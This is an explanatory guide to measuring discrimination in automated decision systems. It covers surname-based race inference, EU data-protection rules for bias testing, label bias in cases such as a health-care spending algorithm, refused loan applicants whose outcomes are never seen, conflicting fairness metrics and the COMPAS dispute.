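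Another option is to link the data to a source that already contains the characteristic. Researchers have matched credit scores to mortgage files, for instance, and bank accounts to voter registers. Six US states ask voters for their race when they register. Linking can be expensive, and privacy rules may forbid it. It also leaves out anyone who appears in only one of the datasets, such as bank customers who have never registered to vote.

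### Inferring membership from a surname and address

American lenders have to collect applicants' race and ethnicity for mortgages but generally may not do so for car loans or credit cards. Regulators testing those loans for discrimination therefore had to estimate race. The usual method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines census data on surnames with data on where each group lives. Regulators used it to support a $98 million penalty against a car lender, and the case was controversial partly because studies suggested that the method overstated gaps.

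BISG is an application of Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability when new evidence arrives. The surname gives a starting probability, and the address changes it. Suppose that 60% of people with a certain surname belong to group X and 40% to group Y. The applicant lives in an area that is home to 0.1% of all members of X in the country and 0.3% of all members of Y. To get the probability for each group, multiply its surname figure by its area figure, then divide by the total for both groups:

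- X: 0.60 × 0.001 = 0.0006
- Y: 0.40 × 0.003 = 0.0012
- Total: 0.0018
- Probability of X: 0.0006 / 0.0018 = one third
- Probability of Y: 0.0012 / 0.0018 = two thirds

Judging by surname alone, the person was more likely to belong to X, but a member of Y is three times as likely as a member of X to live in this area, which outweighs the surname evidence. The area figures are shares of each group's national population. Using the area's own ethnic composition instead is an easy mistake and gives a different answer.

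The calculation assumes that surname and address are unrelated within each group. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, point out that relatives who share a surname often live near each other, which breaks this assumption. The method also needs a table of surnames by ethnic group, which few countries have. *ℓBISG* (2026) offers a version that uses lists of names associated with each group instead.

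Xin and colleagues tested an extended version, which also uses first names, on 1.85 million voters in North Carolina who had reported their own race. They reported 73.9% accuracy for Black voters, but this figure is equivalent to precision, the share of people labelled Black who were Black. Of the 433,825 voters who said they were Black, the method identified only 65% as Black and labelled 140,072 as White.

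It is also less reliable for some women, because many take their husband's surname. Dasanaike (2026), in *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation*, used voter records from six states and found that the extended method correctly identified 64.8% of Asian men but only 55.2% of Asian women. Leaving out women who shared a surname with a partner of another race removed about half of this difference. Among Hispanic voters, the difference between men and women was 2.5 percentage points at ages 18 to 25 and 9.7 points at 36 to 50, when many women have married. An assessor who relies on inferred race will therefore misclassify Asian and Hispanic women more often than men in the same groups.

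### How inferred membership distorts a gap

These mistakes do not cancel out, because the clues used to infer someone's group are often also related to the outcome. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with two neighbourhoods of 100 people. The richer one has 70 members of group A and 30 of group B, and the poorer one has 30 of A and 70 of B. A lender approves everyone in the richer neighbourhood and nobody in the poorer one, so 70% of A and 30% of B get loans, a gap of 40 points. An assessor who knows only the addresses would label everyone in the richer neighbourhood as A and everyone in the poorer one as B, and so would measure a gap of 100 points.

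The assessor can use the probabilities as weights instead of giving each person one label. Each resident of the richer neighbourhood counts as 0.7 of a member of A and 0.3 of a member of B. This gives the correct answer of 40 points here, because the lender treats neighbours alike. Now suppose the lender ignores the neighbourhood and approves 80% of A and 60% of B everywhere.

| Lender's policy | True gap | Gap using the likeliest group | Gap using weights |
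|---|---|---|---|
| Approves the richer neighbourhood only | 40 points | 100 points | 40 points |
| Approves 80% of A and 60% of B | 20 points | 8 points | 3.2 points |

Weighting gives all neighbours the same average approval rate, so it hides most of the difference between them. This is a serious weakness because many assessments are meant to detect unequal treatment of people in similar circumstances.

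Chen and colleagues estimated race from addresses alone in about 17 million real mortgage applications where race was known. Giving each applicant a single label overstated the gaps between White applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants, while weighting applicants by their probability of belonging to each group understated them. Labelling only applicants whose group was at least 90% certain increased the overstatement and left 63% of applicants without a label.

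Later studies show that the direction of the error depends on the setting:

- **Small-business loans.** Greenwald, Howell and colleagues (2024), in *Regulatory Arbitrage or Random Errors?*, found that BISG errors reduced measured racial gaps in approval by 43%. The errors were related to wealth, and *STRATA* (2025) notes that the method often mistakes members of minorities in affluent areas for White people.
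- **Car insurance.** Xin and colleagues assigned North Carolina voters the average premium for their postcode, age and sex. The gap between Black and White voters was 2.66 using reported race and 3.42 using inferred race, while the gap between Hispanic and White voters fell from 3.55 to 3.32.
- **Pandemic business loans.** Albright and Gamboa-Arbelaez compared seven methods on 267,212 loans and measured racial gaps in borrowing from online lenders. Some methods overstated the gaps, some understated them, and some showed the wrong group ahead.

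The insurance study shows how labelling errors can make the measured gap either too small or too large. Labelling some White voters as Black makes the two groups look more alike, and this alone would have reduced the gap to 1.71. But the method's mistakes and the premiums both depended on the postcode, and this pushed the measured gap above the true one.

*Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023) introduces a correction called BIRDiE. It assumes that among people of the same race in the same area, surname is unrelated to the outcome. In the loan data, its estimates came close to the true gaps between White, Black and Hispanic borrowers. They were less accurate for Asian borrowers, whose surnames also indicate a country of origin. Surnames taken at marriage can violate the assumption too. When Dasanaike applied BIRDiE to party registration, it nearly doubled the gap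 between Asian women and men.

A report should present a gap calculated from inferred group membership as a rough estimate and include results from more than one method. If possible, the assessor should ask a random sample of people which group they belong to and check how far off the inferred figures are. Inferred membership is too unreliable for decisions about any individual.

### Sensitive data and Article 4a

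Testing for discrimination by ethnicity requires data on ethnicity, which is among the data that privacy law protects most strictly. People have good reason to worry about giving this data to an organisation they suspect of discrimination, because it could leak or be used for another purpose and leave them worse off.

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits the use of "special categories" of personal data, including ethnic origin, religion, political opinions, trade union membership, health and sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. Sex and age are not on the list, so an organisation can compare women with men, or older with younger people, under the ordinary data protection rules. Inferring ethnicity from surnames is unlikely to avoid the stricter rules, because the EU's Court of Justice held in 2022 that they also cover data that reveal sensitive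 details indirectly.

The AI Act's original exception for testing covered only providers of high-risk systems, the companies that develop them or put them on the market. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, replaced it with Article 4a, which has been in force since July 2026. The new article also covers providers of other AI systems and models, and "deployers", the organisations that use AI systems. For example, a town council that uses software to score permit applications can now rely on the exception. Providers of high-risk systems can already use it to prepare for their postponed testing duties.

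Anyone relying on Article 4a must show that using the data is "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias. For the newly included organisations, the bias must also be likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or to cause unlawful discrimination. The European Commission had proposed requiring only that the processing be "necessary", but the Council and the Parliament insisted on the stricter test, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The EU's data protection bodies had asked for the stricter test in January.

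The organisation must also meet all of these conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- Technical limits prevent reuse, and strong security measures protect the data, including replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents that access.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to it.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
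- Its records explain why it needed the data and why nothing else would have worked.

The ban on access by other parties could complicate independent audits, because the article makes no explicit exception for outside auditors. A cautious organisation would have its own staff run the auditor's calculations and share only the totals for each group. Deleting the data makes it harder to repeat a test a year later, so the organisation should keep the group totals and plan how it will collect new data.

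The strict necessity requirement also limits how much data an organisation can collect. If a sample of 3,000 applicants is large enough to measure the gap, an employer would struggle to justify recording the ethnicity of all 50,000. Article 4a permits the newly included organisations to test but does not require them to, so a company can still avoid finding out about a gap by not testing, unless another law requires it to test.

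## Checking the data and the labels before measuring

Every error rate compares a system's outputs with the labels. If the labels are wrong more often for one group than for another, a system that repeats those mistakes will look accurate and fair.

Suppose a company wants to predict which applicants will do a job well. It trains a model on the records of 1,000 women and 1,000 men it already employs, with their managers' ratings as the label. In each group, 500 people do the job well. The managers rate 450 of these men as good but only 300 of these women, and they rate nobody else as good. The model learns to reproduce the ratings exactly.

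| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Do the job well | 500 | 500 |
| Get a good rating, and the model selects them | 300 | 450 |
| False negative rate against the ratings | 0% | 0% |
| False negative rate against actual performance | 40% | 10% |

An assessor who has only the ratings will report that the model makes no mistakes for either sex, although it rejects 40% of the capable women. The selection rates differ, at 30% for women and 45% for men, but the ratings seem to explain the gap because fewer women are rated good at the job.

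Researchers often assume that labels are correct. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) studies software that outlines objects in pictures such as medical scans. It criticises earlier work for assuming that the reference outlines were correct and blaming every gap on the model. Label errors can also undermine attempts to make a model fairer. *GFLC* (2025) reviews experiments in which some methods designed for fairness produced more biased models than ordinary methods did when the labels contained errors.

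### Who is in the data, and what it records about them

The assessor should start by counting the people in each group and the number of them with a positive label. A large dataset can still contain very few positive cases from one group. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* reports that Fitzpatrick17k, a public collection of images of skin conditions, is 86% light skin. A random test set of 1,000 of its images would include about 140 of dark skin, only about 27 of them with a positive label. One extra missed case would raise the false negative rate for dark skin by almost 4 percentage points, compared with 0.4 points for light skin.

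The next check is whether the data resemble the people the system will be used on. The Alan Turing Institute's *AI Fairness as a contextual and multi-valent concept* gives the example of software that filters CVs at a company that long recruited men from elite universities. If the company now advertises more widely, its past applicants do not represent its future ones well. Comparing the share of women in the old and new data is not enough, because the women may differ too. Those who applied ten years ago may have been mostly recent graduates, while many who apply today are returning from a career break. The institute recommends keeping a "dataset factsheet", a running record of where the data came from, how the team processed them and how it judged questions such as whether they are representative.

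For each input, the assessor should then calculate the share of each group with no recorded value. Missing values can mislead a model, especially if the developer replaces them with an average. *Artificial Intelligence and Algorithmic Bias in Burn Care* describes unequal use of laboratory tests in intensive care, including tests for lactate, a substance in the blood that helps doctors recognise severe infection. A model trained on these records has less information about the patients whom doctors tested less often.

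Recorded values can be less accurate for one group, and counting missing values will not reveal this. Pulse oximeters, the finger clips that estimate blood oxygen, vary in accuracy between racial groups because of differences in skin, according to *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine*. Finding this error requires comparing the readings with a more reliable measurement for some patients in each group. An accurate input can also be a poor measure of what the developer wants to know. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) gives the example of a lender that measures job stability by days worked in the past three years, which underrates the stability of women who took maternity leave.

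### Tracing the labels and testing them again

The assessor should find out who assigned each label, by what rule and with what information. Some labels follow from a fixed rule, such as "missed three payments in a row". Others record someone's opinion, and the Alan Turing Institute warns that prejudiced interview scores or rankings become the "ground truth" that a model learns to copy. Even medical diagnoses can depend on a doctor's judgement and on which tests the clinic could afford.

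Fairlearn advises checking what a label such as "qualified" measures before counting how many qualified people the system rejects. In its example, a company has no record of which candidates it finally recommended, so the assessor treats those who passed the first stage of screening as qualified. This could hide the harm the assessor is looking for, because if the first stage unfairly removed women, they would not count as qualified and rejecting them would not count as an error.

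Where labels depend on judgement, new reviewers should relabel a random sample of cases using the original evidence, without seeing the old label or the person's group. Two reviewers should judge each case independently to show how much careful reviewers disagree. The assessor then compares the old and new labels for each group, as in this invented example.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Cases relabelled | 200 | 200 |
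| Changed from "unqualified" to "qualified" | 36 | 14 |
| Changed from "qualified" to "unqualified" | 10 | 12 |

The direction of the changes matters as much as their number. Reviewers raised men's labels about as often as they lowered them, which suggests ordinary inconsistency. They raised women's labels more than three times as often as they lowered them, so the original labels probably underrated women. *ProbLog4Fairness* shows that a small set of cases with both biased and unbiased labels can be enough to estimate the bias and allow for it in training.

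Blind relabelling can fail because a CV can reveal a person's sex even without a name, and because the new reviewers may share the old ones' prejudices. It is also no use when the label records an event, such as whether a borrower repaid a loan, rather than someone's judgement.

### Four faults and whether more data would help

People often respond to a suspected data problem by collecting more data, which solves only some of these faults.

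| Fault | Example | Would more data help? |
|---|---|---|
| Too few examples of a group | A model for skin conditions learns from few images of dark skin | Yes, if the new images show dark skin |
| Accurate records of past injustice | Employers discriminate against disabled people, who then find it harder to repay loans | No, because the records are already correct |
| A stand-in label, which measures something other than what the decision is about | A hospital uses medical spending to measure illness | No, unless the new data measure illness |
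| Outcomes known only for people selected earlier | A lender never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid | Only if the new data cover people it would normally refuse |

Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus give an example about disability in a 2020 article, which Stoyanovich and Wood reprint for their students in *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*. A lender could pass a test based on error rates by approving the same share of creditworthy applicants with and without disabilities. The test would still leave out people who would have been creditworthy if an employer had treated them fairly. That unfair treatment is social bias, so someone has to decide whether the lender should make up for it.

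Wrong labels may do more harm than too few examples, though the latter is probably the best-known of these faults. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* compared the two by damaging the training data in seven datasets and testing the resulting models on undamaged data. Some runs removed some or all members of the disadvantaged group, and others changed that group's positive labels to negative. Removing people did less harm than is commonly claimed, while wrong labels did much more, especially when the inputs contained strong proxy features. This is likely because a model trained on one group can still work for another if similar patterns hold in both, whereas wrong labels teach it a false pattern, which proxy features let it apply to members of the disadvantaged group.

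The experiment treated the original labels as correct, which is doubtful for at least one dataset because its label, reoffending, depended partly on policing. The researchers also kept the disadvantaged group in the test data. An assessor with only 27 positive cases can't do the same, so a shortage of examples may still make the gap impossible to measure.

### The health-care algorithm that predicted spending

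The best-known stand-in label comes from American health care. Hospitals and insurers use software to choose patients for programmes that give people with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, they apply such software to about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used example, which did not use race, with data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large teaching hospital. Patients with risk scores in the top 3% qualified automatically, and those between the 55th and 97th percentiles were referred to their doctor for consideration.

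The developer had trained the algorithm to predict each patient's medical costs in the following year. By that label, it treated Black and White patients alike, since those with the same score went on to have similar costs. At the median score, costs averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the cut-off for automatic selection, they had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. They also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes and anaemia.

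Both findings can be true because the health system spent about $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. All the patients had insurance, so lack of cover can't explain the difference. The researchers cite other research on the difficulty of getting to appointments or taking time off work, on Black patients' lower trust in the health system and on how doctors perceive them. A model that predicts spending correctly will therefore underestimate how ill these patients are.

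Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer selection to measure the effect on who got help. They replaced healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of automatically selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They then trained three new models on the same kind of data, changing only the label, and looked at the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

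| Label used for training | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all spending that the top 3% account for | Share of all active chronic conditions that the top 3% account for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable spending (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

All three models found patients who were both expensive and ill, so a developer could have defended any of them. Yet the share of Black patients among those found was almost twice as high with the illness label as with the spending label. Even with the illness label, the share was well below the simulation's 46.5%, probably because the simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which a model has to predict.

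Having doctors review the scores made little difference. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who joined the programme. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health would have given 26.9%. The software's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. When the manufacturer and the researchers together tried a label that combined health with spending, the excess illness among Black patients at the same score fell by 84%.

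One argument for predicting spending is that the programme is partly meant to save money. Auerbach, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms*, tested whether the hospital had to accept the disparity to achieve its aims. When they judged algorithms by how ill the selected patients were, they found that the difference between Black and White patients could fall by 64% with no loss of accuracy for either group. When they judged accuracy by spending instead, they could not show that a better algorithm existed. The case for predicting spending therefore depends on the programme's purpose. Even if that purpose is to save money, avoidable spending would be a better label than total spending, because Obermeyer and colleagues cite evidence that these programmes mainly prevent emergencies and do not lower costs overall.

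*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that spending would have passed conventional tests of validity, because it reliably measures how much care people use. It fails as a measure of need when some groups find it harder to get care. In *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care*, Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025) offer an automatic way to flag such problems, which estimates how much data a small neural network needs to learn the patterns in each group's records. If two groups with the same label need different amounts, the label may cover different kinds of patients. With only 1,024 patients from the same health-care data, the method found a clear difference between high-risk Black and White patients when the label was spending, but none when it was chronic conditions. This is encouraging, though the researchers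 already knew which label was at fault. Groups can also differ for harmless reasons, so someone should trace a flagged label before concluding that it is faulty.

### Applicants the lender refused

A lender never sees whether refused applicants would have repaid. This selective labels problem also affects bail, because a judge who keeps a defendant in jail never finds out whether that person would have returned to court.

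Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications from each of two groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 800 | 600 |
| Approved and repaid | 720 | 540 |
| Refused | 200 | 400 |
| Share of creditworthy applicants refused, with no assumptions | 0–22% | 0–43% |
| The same, if refused applicants would default at one to three times the rate of approved ones | 16–20% | 34–40% |

Among approved applicants, 90% repaid in both groups, so an assessor who looks only at them will find no difference. The selection rates do differ, at 80% for group A and 60% for group B, and *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) notes that these rates can be calculated without labels. But the lender may reply that group B included more bad risks. To check this, the assessor needs to know how many of the 600 refused applicants would have repaid, and those outcomes are unknown.

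The assessor can still work out the lowest and highest possible share of creditworthy applicants that the lender refused. For group B, the share is 0% if all 400 refused applicants would have defaulted, and 43% (400 of 940 creditworthy applicants) if they all would have repaid. For group A, the range is 0 to 22%, so without further assumptions either group could be worse off.

Lenders usually refuse the riskier applicants, so it is reasonable to assume that refused applicants would default at least as often as approved ones, 10% of whom defaulted. If refused applicants would default at most three times as often, the ranges no longer overlap, and group B is clearly worse off. The ranges would meet only if refused applicants could be about 6.6 times as likely to default as approved ones, so the lender would have to argue that about two-thirds of the people it refused in group B would have defaulted.

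A common shortcut is to fill in the missing labels with predictions from a model trained on approved applicants. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) combines such predictions with weights. If the lender approved one in four applicants with a certain profile, each approved applicant would count as four people. This gives a single figure instead of a range, but it assumes that approved and refused applicants with the same recorded details would repay equally often. The assumption fails if a loan officer noticed something that isn't in the file, or if safer applicants accepted a better offer from another bank.

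Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, allow for such hidden differences. They studied 372,346 applications for personal loans at Commonwealth Bank of Australia, about a third of which led to a loan. They trained a credit score on past borrowers and calculated its mean square error, the average squared difference between the predicted probability of default and the actual outcome. Among borrowers, the error was 24% larger for those with below-median incomes. They then allowed for a higher default rate among applicants without loans than among borrowers with the same recorded details. The ranges of possible error for the two income groups began to overlap when that rate was allowed to be up to 1.69 times as high.

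A bank could plausibly argue for a difference of that size, so the evidence of a gap is suggestive but not conclusive. Rambachan and colleagues found almost no difference between the income groups, even among borrowers, in how well the score ranked people by risk.

Some conclusions hold whatever the missing outcomes are. Suppose a lender approved 80% of past applicants with a certain profile, and 90% of those repaid. At least 72% of all applicants with that profile would repay, even if everyone refused would have defaulted. A new model that refuses this profile is therefore wrong about most of these people and would make fewer errors by approving them. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) extends this reasoning to whole algorithms. Its method can sometimes prove that an alternative algorithm would be more accurate for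 both groups without widening the gap in selection rates, whatever the refused applicants would have done. So far this is a mathematical result, and the researchers are still working on applications to real data.

### Finding evidence about refused applicants

Other lenders' records can narrow the range, because some refused applicants borrow elsewhere and credit files may show whether they repaid. But the other loan may have had a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The records also can't show whether people refused by every lender would have repaid. Repayment elsewhere is a stand-in label too, so it needs the same checks as any other.

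If a lender assigns applications to loan officers at random, differences between the officers can help estimate how some refused applicants would have behaved. Suppose a strict officer approves 500 out of 1,000 applicants, of whom 25 default, and a lenient one approves 800 out of 1,000, of whom 64 default. Random assignment makes the two sets of applicants similar, so the lenient officer's 300 extra approvals account for about 39 extra defaults. This gives an estimated default rate of 13% for applicants whom only the strict officer refused. The calculation assumes that the lenient officer would approve everyone the strict one approves. Rambachan and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because officers differ in what they look for as well as in how strict they are, and they use random assignment only to narrow the range of possible values. The calculation also provides no evidence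 about the 200 applicants whom even the lenient officer refused.

A lender gets the most direct evidence by lending to a small random sample of applicants whom the model would refuse. It will lose money on some of these loans, and some borrowers will end up with debts they can't repay, so it should keep the loans small and may have to exclude the riskiest applicants. The outcomes of any applicants it excludes would still be unknown, so the assessor should report them as a range.

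## Choosing a fairness metric, and why the metrics conflict

After checking the labels, the assessor has to decide which rates should be equal across groups. Adding a second group to the loan example shows how much this choice matters. In group A, 500 of 1,000 applicants would repay. In group B, only 200 of 1,000 would. The system approves 160 of those 200 and 160 of the other 800.

| | Group A | Group B |
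|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 20% |
| Selection rate | 50% | 32% |
| False negative rate | 20% | 20% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 20% |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Precision | 80% | 50% |

The bank can truthfully report that it makes each kind of mistake at the same rate in both groups. An applicant from group B can still correctly object that the group's impact ratio is 0.64 and that half of its borrowers default, compared with a fifth of group A's.

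### Seven definitions

In the formulas below, TP, FP, TN and FN are one group's counts of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives. A system satisfies a metric if the quantity in the second column is the same for every group.

| Metric | Quantity that must be equal | Meaning for loans |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Selection rate: (TP + FP) / (TP + FP + TN + FN) | The bank approves the same share of each group |
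| Equal accuracy | (TP + TN) / (TP + FP + TN + FN) | The bank is right equally often |
| Equal false positive rates | FP / (FP + TN) | Of the people who would not repay, the same share get a loan |
| Equal false negative rates | FN / (FN + TP) | Of the people who would repay, the bank refuses the same share |
| Equalised odds | Both the false positive rate and the false negative rate | Both of the previous two statements hold |
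| Equal precision | TP / (TP + FP) | Of the people approved, the same share repay |
| Calibration | For every score: people with that score and a positive label / all people with that score | Applicants with the same score repay equally often, whatever their group |

Demographic parity is also called "statistical parity", equal false negative rates are called "equal opportunity", and equal precision is called "predictive parity". The loan system satisfies equal accuracy and equalised odds but fails demographic parity and equal precision.

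### Selection rates and accuracy

Demographic parity protects each group's share of whatever the system gives out. It is the only metric in the table that doesn't use labels, so wrong labels can't distort it. Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics* recommends it when the data misrepresent people or accurately describe an unjust situation. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, considers it suitable for jobs and university places, where law or policy may call for proportional selection, but hard to justify for predicting crime.

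If the groups do differ in the relevant way, demographic parity can hurt the people it is supposed to help. To approve half of group B, the bank would have to lend to at least 300 people who would default. A company can also meet the metric in bad faith. In an example by Barocas and colleagues that Fairlearn quotes, an employer hires from two groups at the same rate but chooses carefully from one and carelessly from the other. The people chosen carelessly do worse at work, which gives their whole group a bad record.

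Overall selection rates can also mislead. In 1973, the University of California, Berkeley, admitted a higher share of male than female graduate applicants, largely because women tended to apply to more competitive departments. Only four of the 85 departments showed bias against women, and six showed bias against men. An assessor should therefore compare selection rates within each department or type of job as well as overall. Fairlearn warns that the 0.80 impact ratio many teams use as a pass mark comes from American employment law and is not valid elsewhere.

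Equal accuracy suits tasks in which every mistake does about the same harm to the same person, such as recognizing a phone owner's handwriting. It is a poor test for lending, because the bank could refuse every applicant in group B and still be correct for 80% of them, the same accuracy as for group A.

### Error rates

When a positive prediction leads to a penalty, equal false positive rates protect people from undeserved harm, such as honest claimants or defendants who would not reoffend. But the rate can fall without anyone being better off. In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) imagine that police start arresting many Black people for minor drug offences, and that courts release them before trial because they are unlikely to commit a violent crime. If courts previously detained 100 of the 500 Black defendants who would not have reoffended, the false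 positive rate was 20%. After police arrest another 500 people who would not reoffend and courts release them, the rate drops to 10%, but the same 100 people are still in jail.

Equal false negative rates protect people who qualify for something good. They suit cases where rejecting a qualified person does much more harm than accepting an unqualified one. A lender that approves 80% of creditworthy applicants in both groups meets this standard, even if it approves 20% of uncreditworthy applicants in group A and 60% in group B. That would leave 480 members of group B with loans they can't repay.

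Equalised odds rules this out by comparing both error rates. Fairlearn recommends it when the labels are sound and the two errors matter about equally. A system that is useless to everyone can still satisfy it. For example, if the bank approved half of each group by lottery, both error rates would be 50% in both groups.

### Precision and calibration

Equal precision matters to whoever acts on the output. A judge who sees "high risk" beside two names will assume it means the same for both. However, precision doesn't account for the people a system passes over. The bank could approve only the 50 safest-looking applicants in group B, of whom 40 repay. Precision would be 80%, as in group A, but the bank would have refused 160 of the group's 200 creditworthy applicants.

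Calibration serves the same purpose for scores. Without it, an official has a reason to treat people with the same score differently according to their group, as Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) note in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. But a bank can produce calibrated scores and still discriminate, by ignoring what it knows about individuals. Suppose 90% of applicants in one district repay and 60% in another, regardless of group. A bank that scores people by district alone gives everyone in the first district 90% and everyone in the second 60%, and these scores are calibrated. If the bank requires 80% and most of group B lives in the second district, it turns away people whose income and credit history would have shown they were safe borrowers. Corbett-Davies and Goel compare this to redlining, the illegal American practice of denying loans to minority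 neighbourhoods.

Calibrated scores don't guarantee equal precision once someone applies a threshold. Say the bank approves everyone who scores above 50%. If the approved applicants in one group all score 90% and those in the other all score 60%, precision is 90% for the first group and 60% for the second.

### Individual and counterfactual fairness

All seven metrics compare groups, so a system can satisfy any of them and still make an arbitrary decision about a particular person. Individual fairness, an idea from the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork and colleagues, requires a system to treat similar people similarly. To test it, someone has to define "similar" for the task. For example, two applicants could count as similar if they have the same income, or if they have the same income after rent. People who disagree about what is fair will probably disagree about this definition too.

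A decision is counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to another group. Testing this requires a causal model, a set of assumptions about which inputs depend on group membership and how. Changing only "female" to "male" in a file and rerunning the model is not enough, because it leaves every other input as it was, including a career break that the person might not have taken as a man. In an example from University of Toronto lecture notes, age affects a student's choice of subject, which affects the mathematics courses they take and, in turn, their physics grade. If the subject is held fixed, changing the age does not change the grade. Whether to hold it fixed depends on whether we regard it as the student's free choice.

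### Why the metrics conflict

Chouldechova derives an identity that connects the base rate, precision and the two error rates. For a group of N people:

- The number of false positives is N × (1 − base rate) × false positive rate.
- The number of true positives is N × base rate × (1 − false negative rate).
- Among people with a positive output, the ratio of false positives to true positives is (1 − precision) / precision.

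Putting the first two expressions into the third and rearranging gives:

false positive rate = base rate / (1 − base rate) × (1 − precision) / precision × (1 − false negative rate)

For group B, this is 0.25 × 1 × 0.8 = 20%, as in the table. For group A, it is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8, also 20%. The false positive rates are equal only because the difference in precision offsets the difference in base rates.

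Suppose the bank also requires 80% precision for group B, with the same false negative rate. Group B's false positive rate must then be 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 5%, a quarter of group A's. No adjustment to the model can make the two rates equal at this precision, because even approving all 200 creditworthy applicants in group B would give a false positive rate of only 6.25%. With unequal base rates, a useful system can equalise precision and both error rates only if it makes no false positives.

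The new gap is not necessarily bad for group B. The same 160 creditworthy people would get loans, and 120 fewer people would default. Yet the impact ratio would fall from 0.64 to 0.40, and an assessor who looked only at false positive rates would report a new disparity of 15 percentage points. The bank would need a model that predicts repayment better for group B to achieve this result, because raising the threshold alone would normally also exclude some creditworthy applicants.

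Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for scores. They consider three conditions:

- Scores are calibrated within each group, so that 70% of the people with a score of 70% have a positive label.
- People with a negative label have the same average score in every group.
- People with a positive label have the same average score in every group.

The theorem states that all three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the system predicts perfectly. The proof is short. Calibration means that the scores in a group add up to its number of positive labels, so the group's average score equals its base rate. Let x be the average score of people with a negative label and y that of people with a positive label. Then

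(1 − base rate) × x + base rate × y = base rate

For group A this simplifies to x = 1 − y, and for group B to x = 0.25 × (1 − y). If x and y are the same in both groups, both equations can hold only when y = 1 and x = 0, which means everyone who would repay scores 100% and everyone else scores zero.

The three conditions can hold approximately only if the base rates are almost equal or the predictions are almost perfect. The theorem also applies to predictions made by people, so a court would still face the conflict if it stopped using software. Kleinberg and colleagues do not recommend which condition to give up. An organisation can keep calibration and equalise one of the two error rates, but according to *Algorithmic Fairness with Monotone Likelihood Ratios*, this essentially requires randomising some of the predictions.

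Demographic parity and equalised odds also conflict when base rates differ. A system can then satisfy both only if people who would repay are no more likely to get a loan than people who wouldn't, as in the lottery.

### The COMPAS dispute

These proofs appeared during a dispute about COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that the score was biased against Black people, which Northpointe, the company behind it, denied.

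ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* examines the 2013 and 2014 scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, which the county used mainly to decide whom to release before trial. Scores run from 1 to 10, and the algorithm does not take race as an input. ProPublica counted a score of 5 or above, which Northpointe labels medium or high risk, as a positive output, and a new arrest within two years as a positive label.

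The data contained an error that went unnoticed for three years. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) found that ProPublica had correctly left out people it couldn't follow for two years, but had mistakenly kept any who had already been arrested again. This added 998 reoffenders to the data. The last two columns show the rates without them.

| | Black, as published | White, as published | Black, corrected | White, corrected |
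|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 3,696 | 2,454 | 3,139 | 2,132 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% | 43% | 30% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% | 28% | 49% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% | 55% | 49% |
| Accuracy | 64% | 67% | 62% | 69% |

ProPublica based its case on error rates. Among defendants with no new arrest, Black people were almost twice as likely as white people to have been labelled higher risk. Among those who were arrested again, white people were much more likely than Black people to have been labelled low risk. ProPublica also compared defendants of the same age and sex who had similar criminal records and the same later outcome, and estimated that Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a higher score.

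In its *Response to ProPublica*, Northpointe "unequivocally rejects" the finding of racial bias. It argues that the right test was precision, which was similar for both groups, and that ProPublica neglected the difference in base rates. ProPublica had published the precision figures itself, describing them as how often COMPAS "correctly predicted recidivism", so readers can easily mistake them for accuracy.

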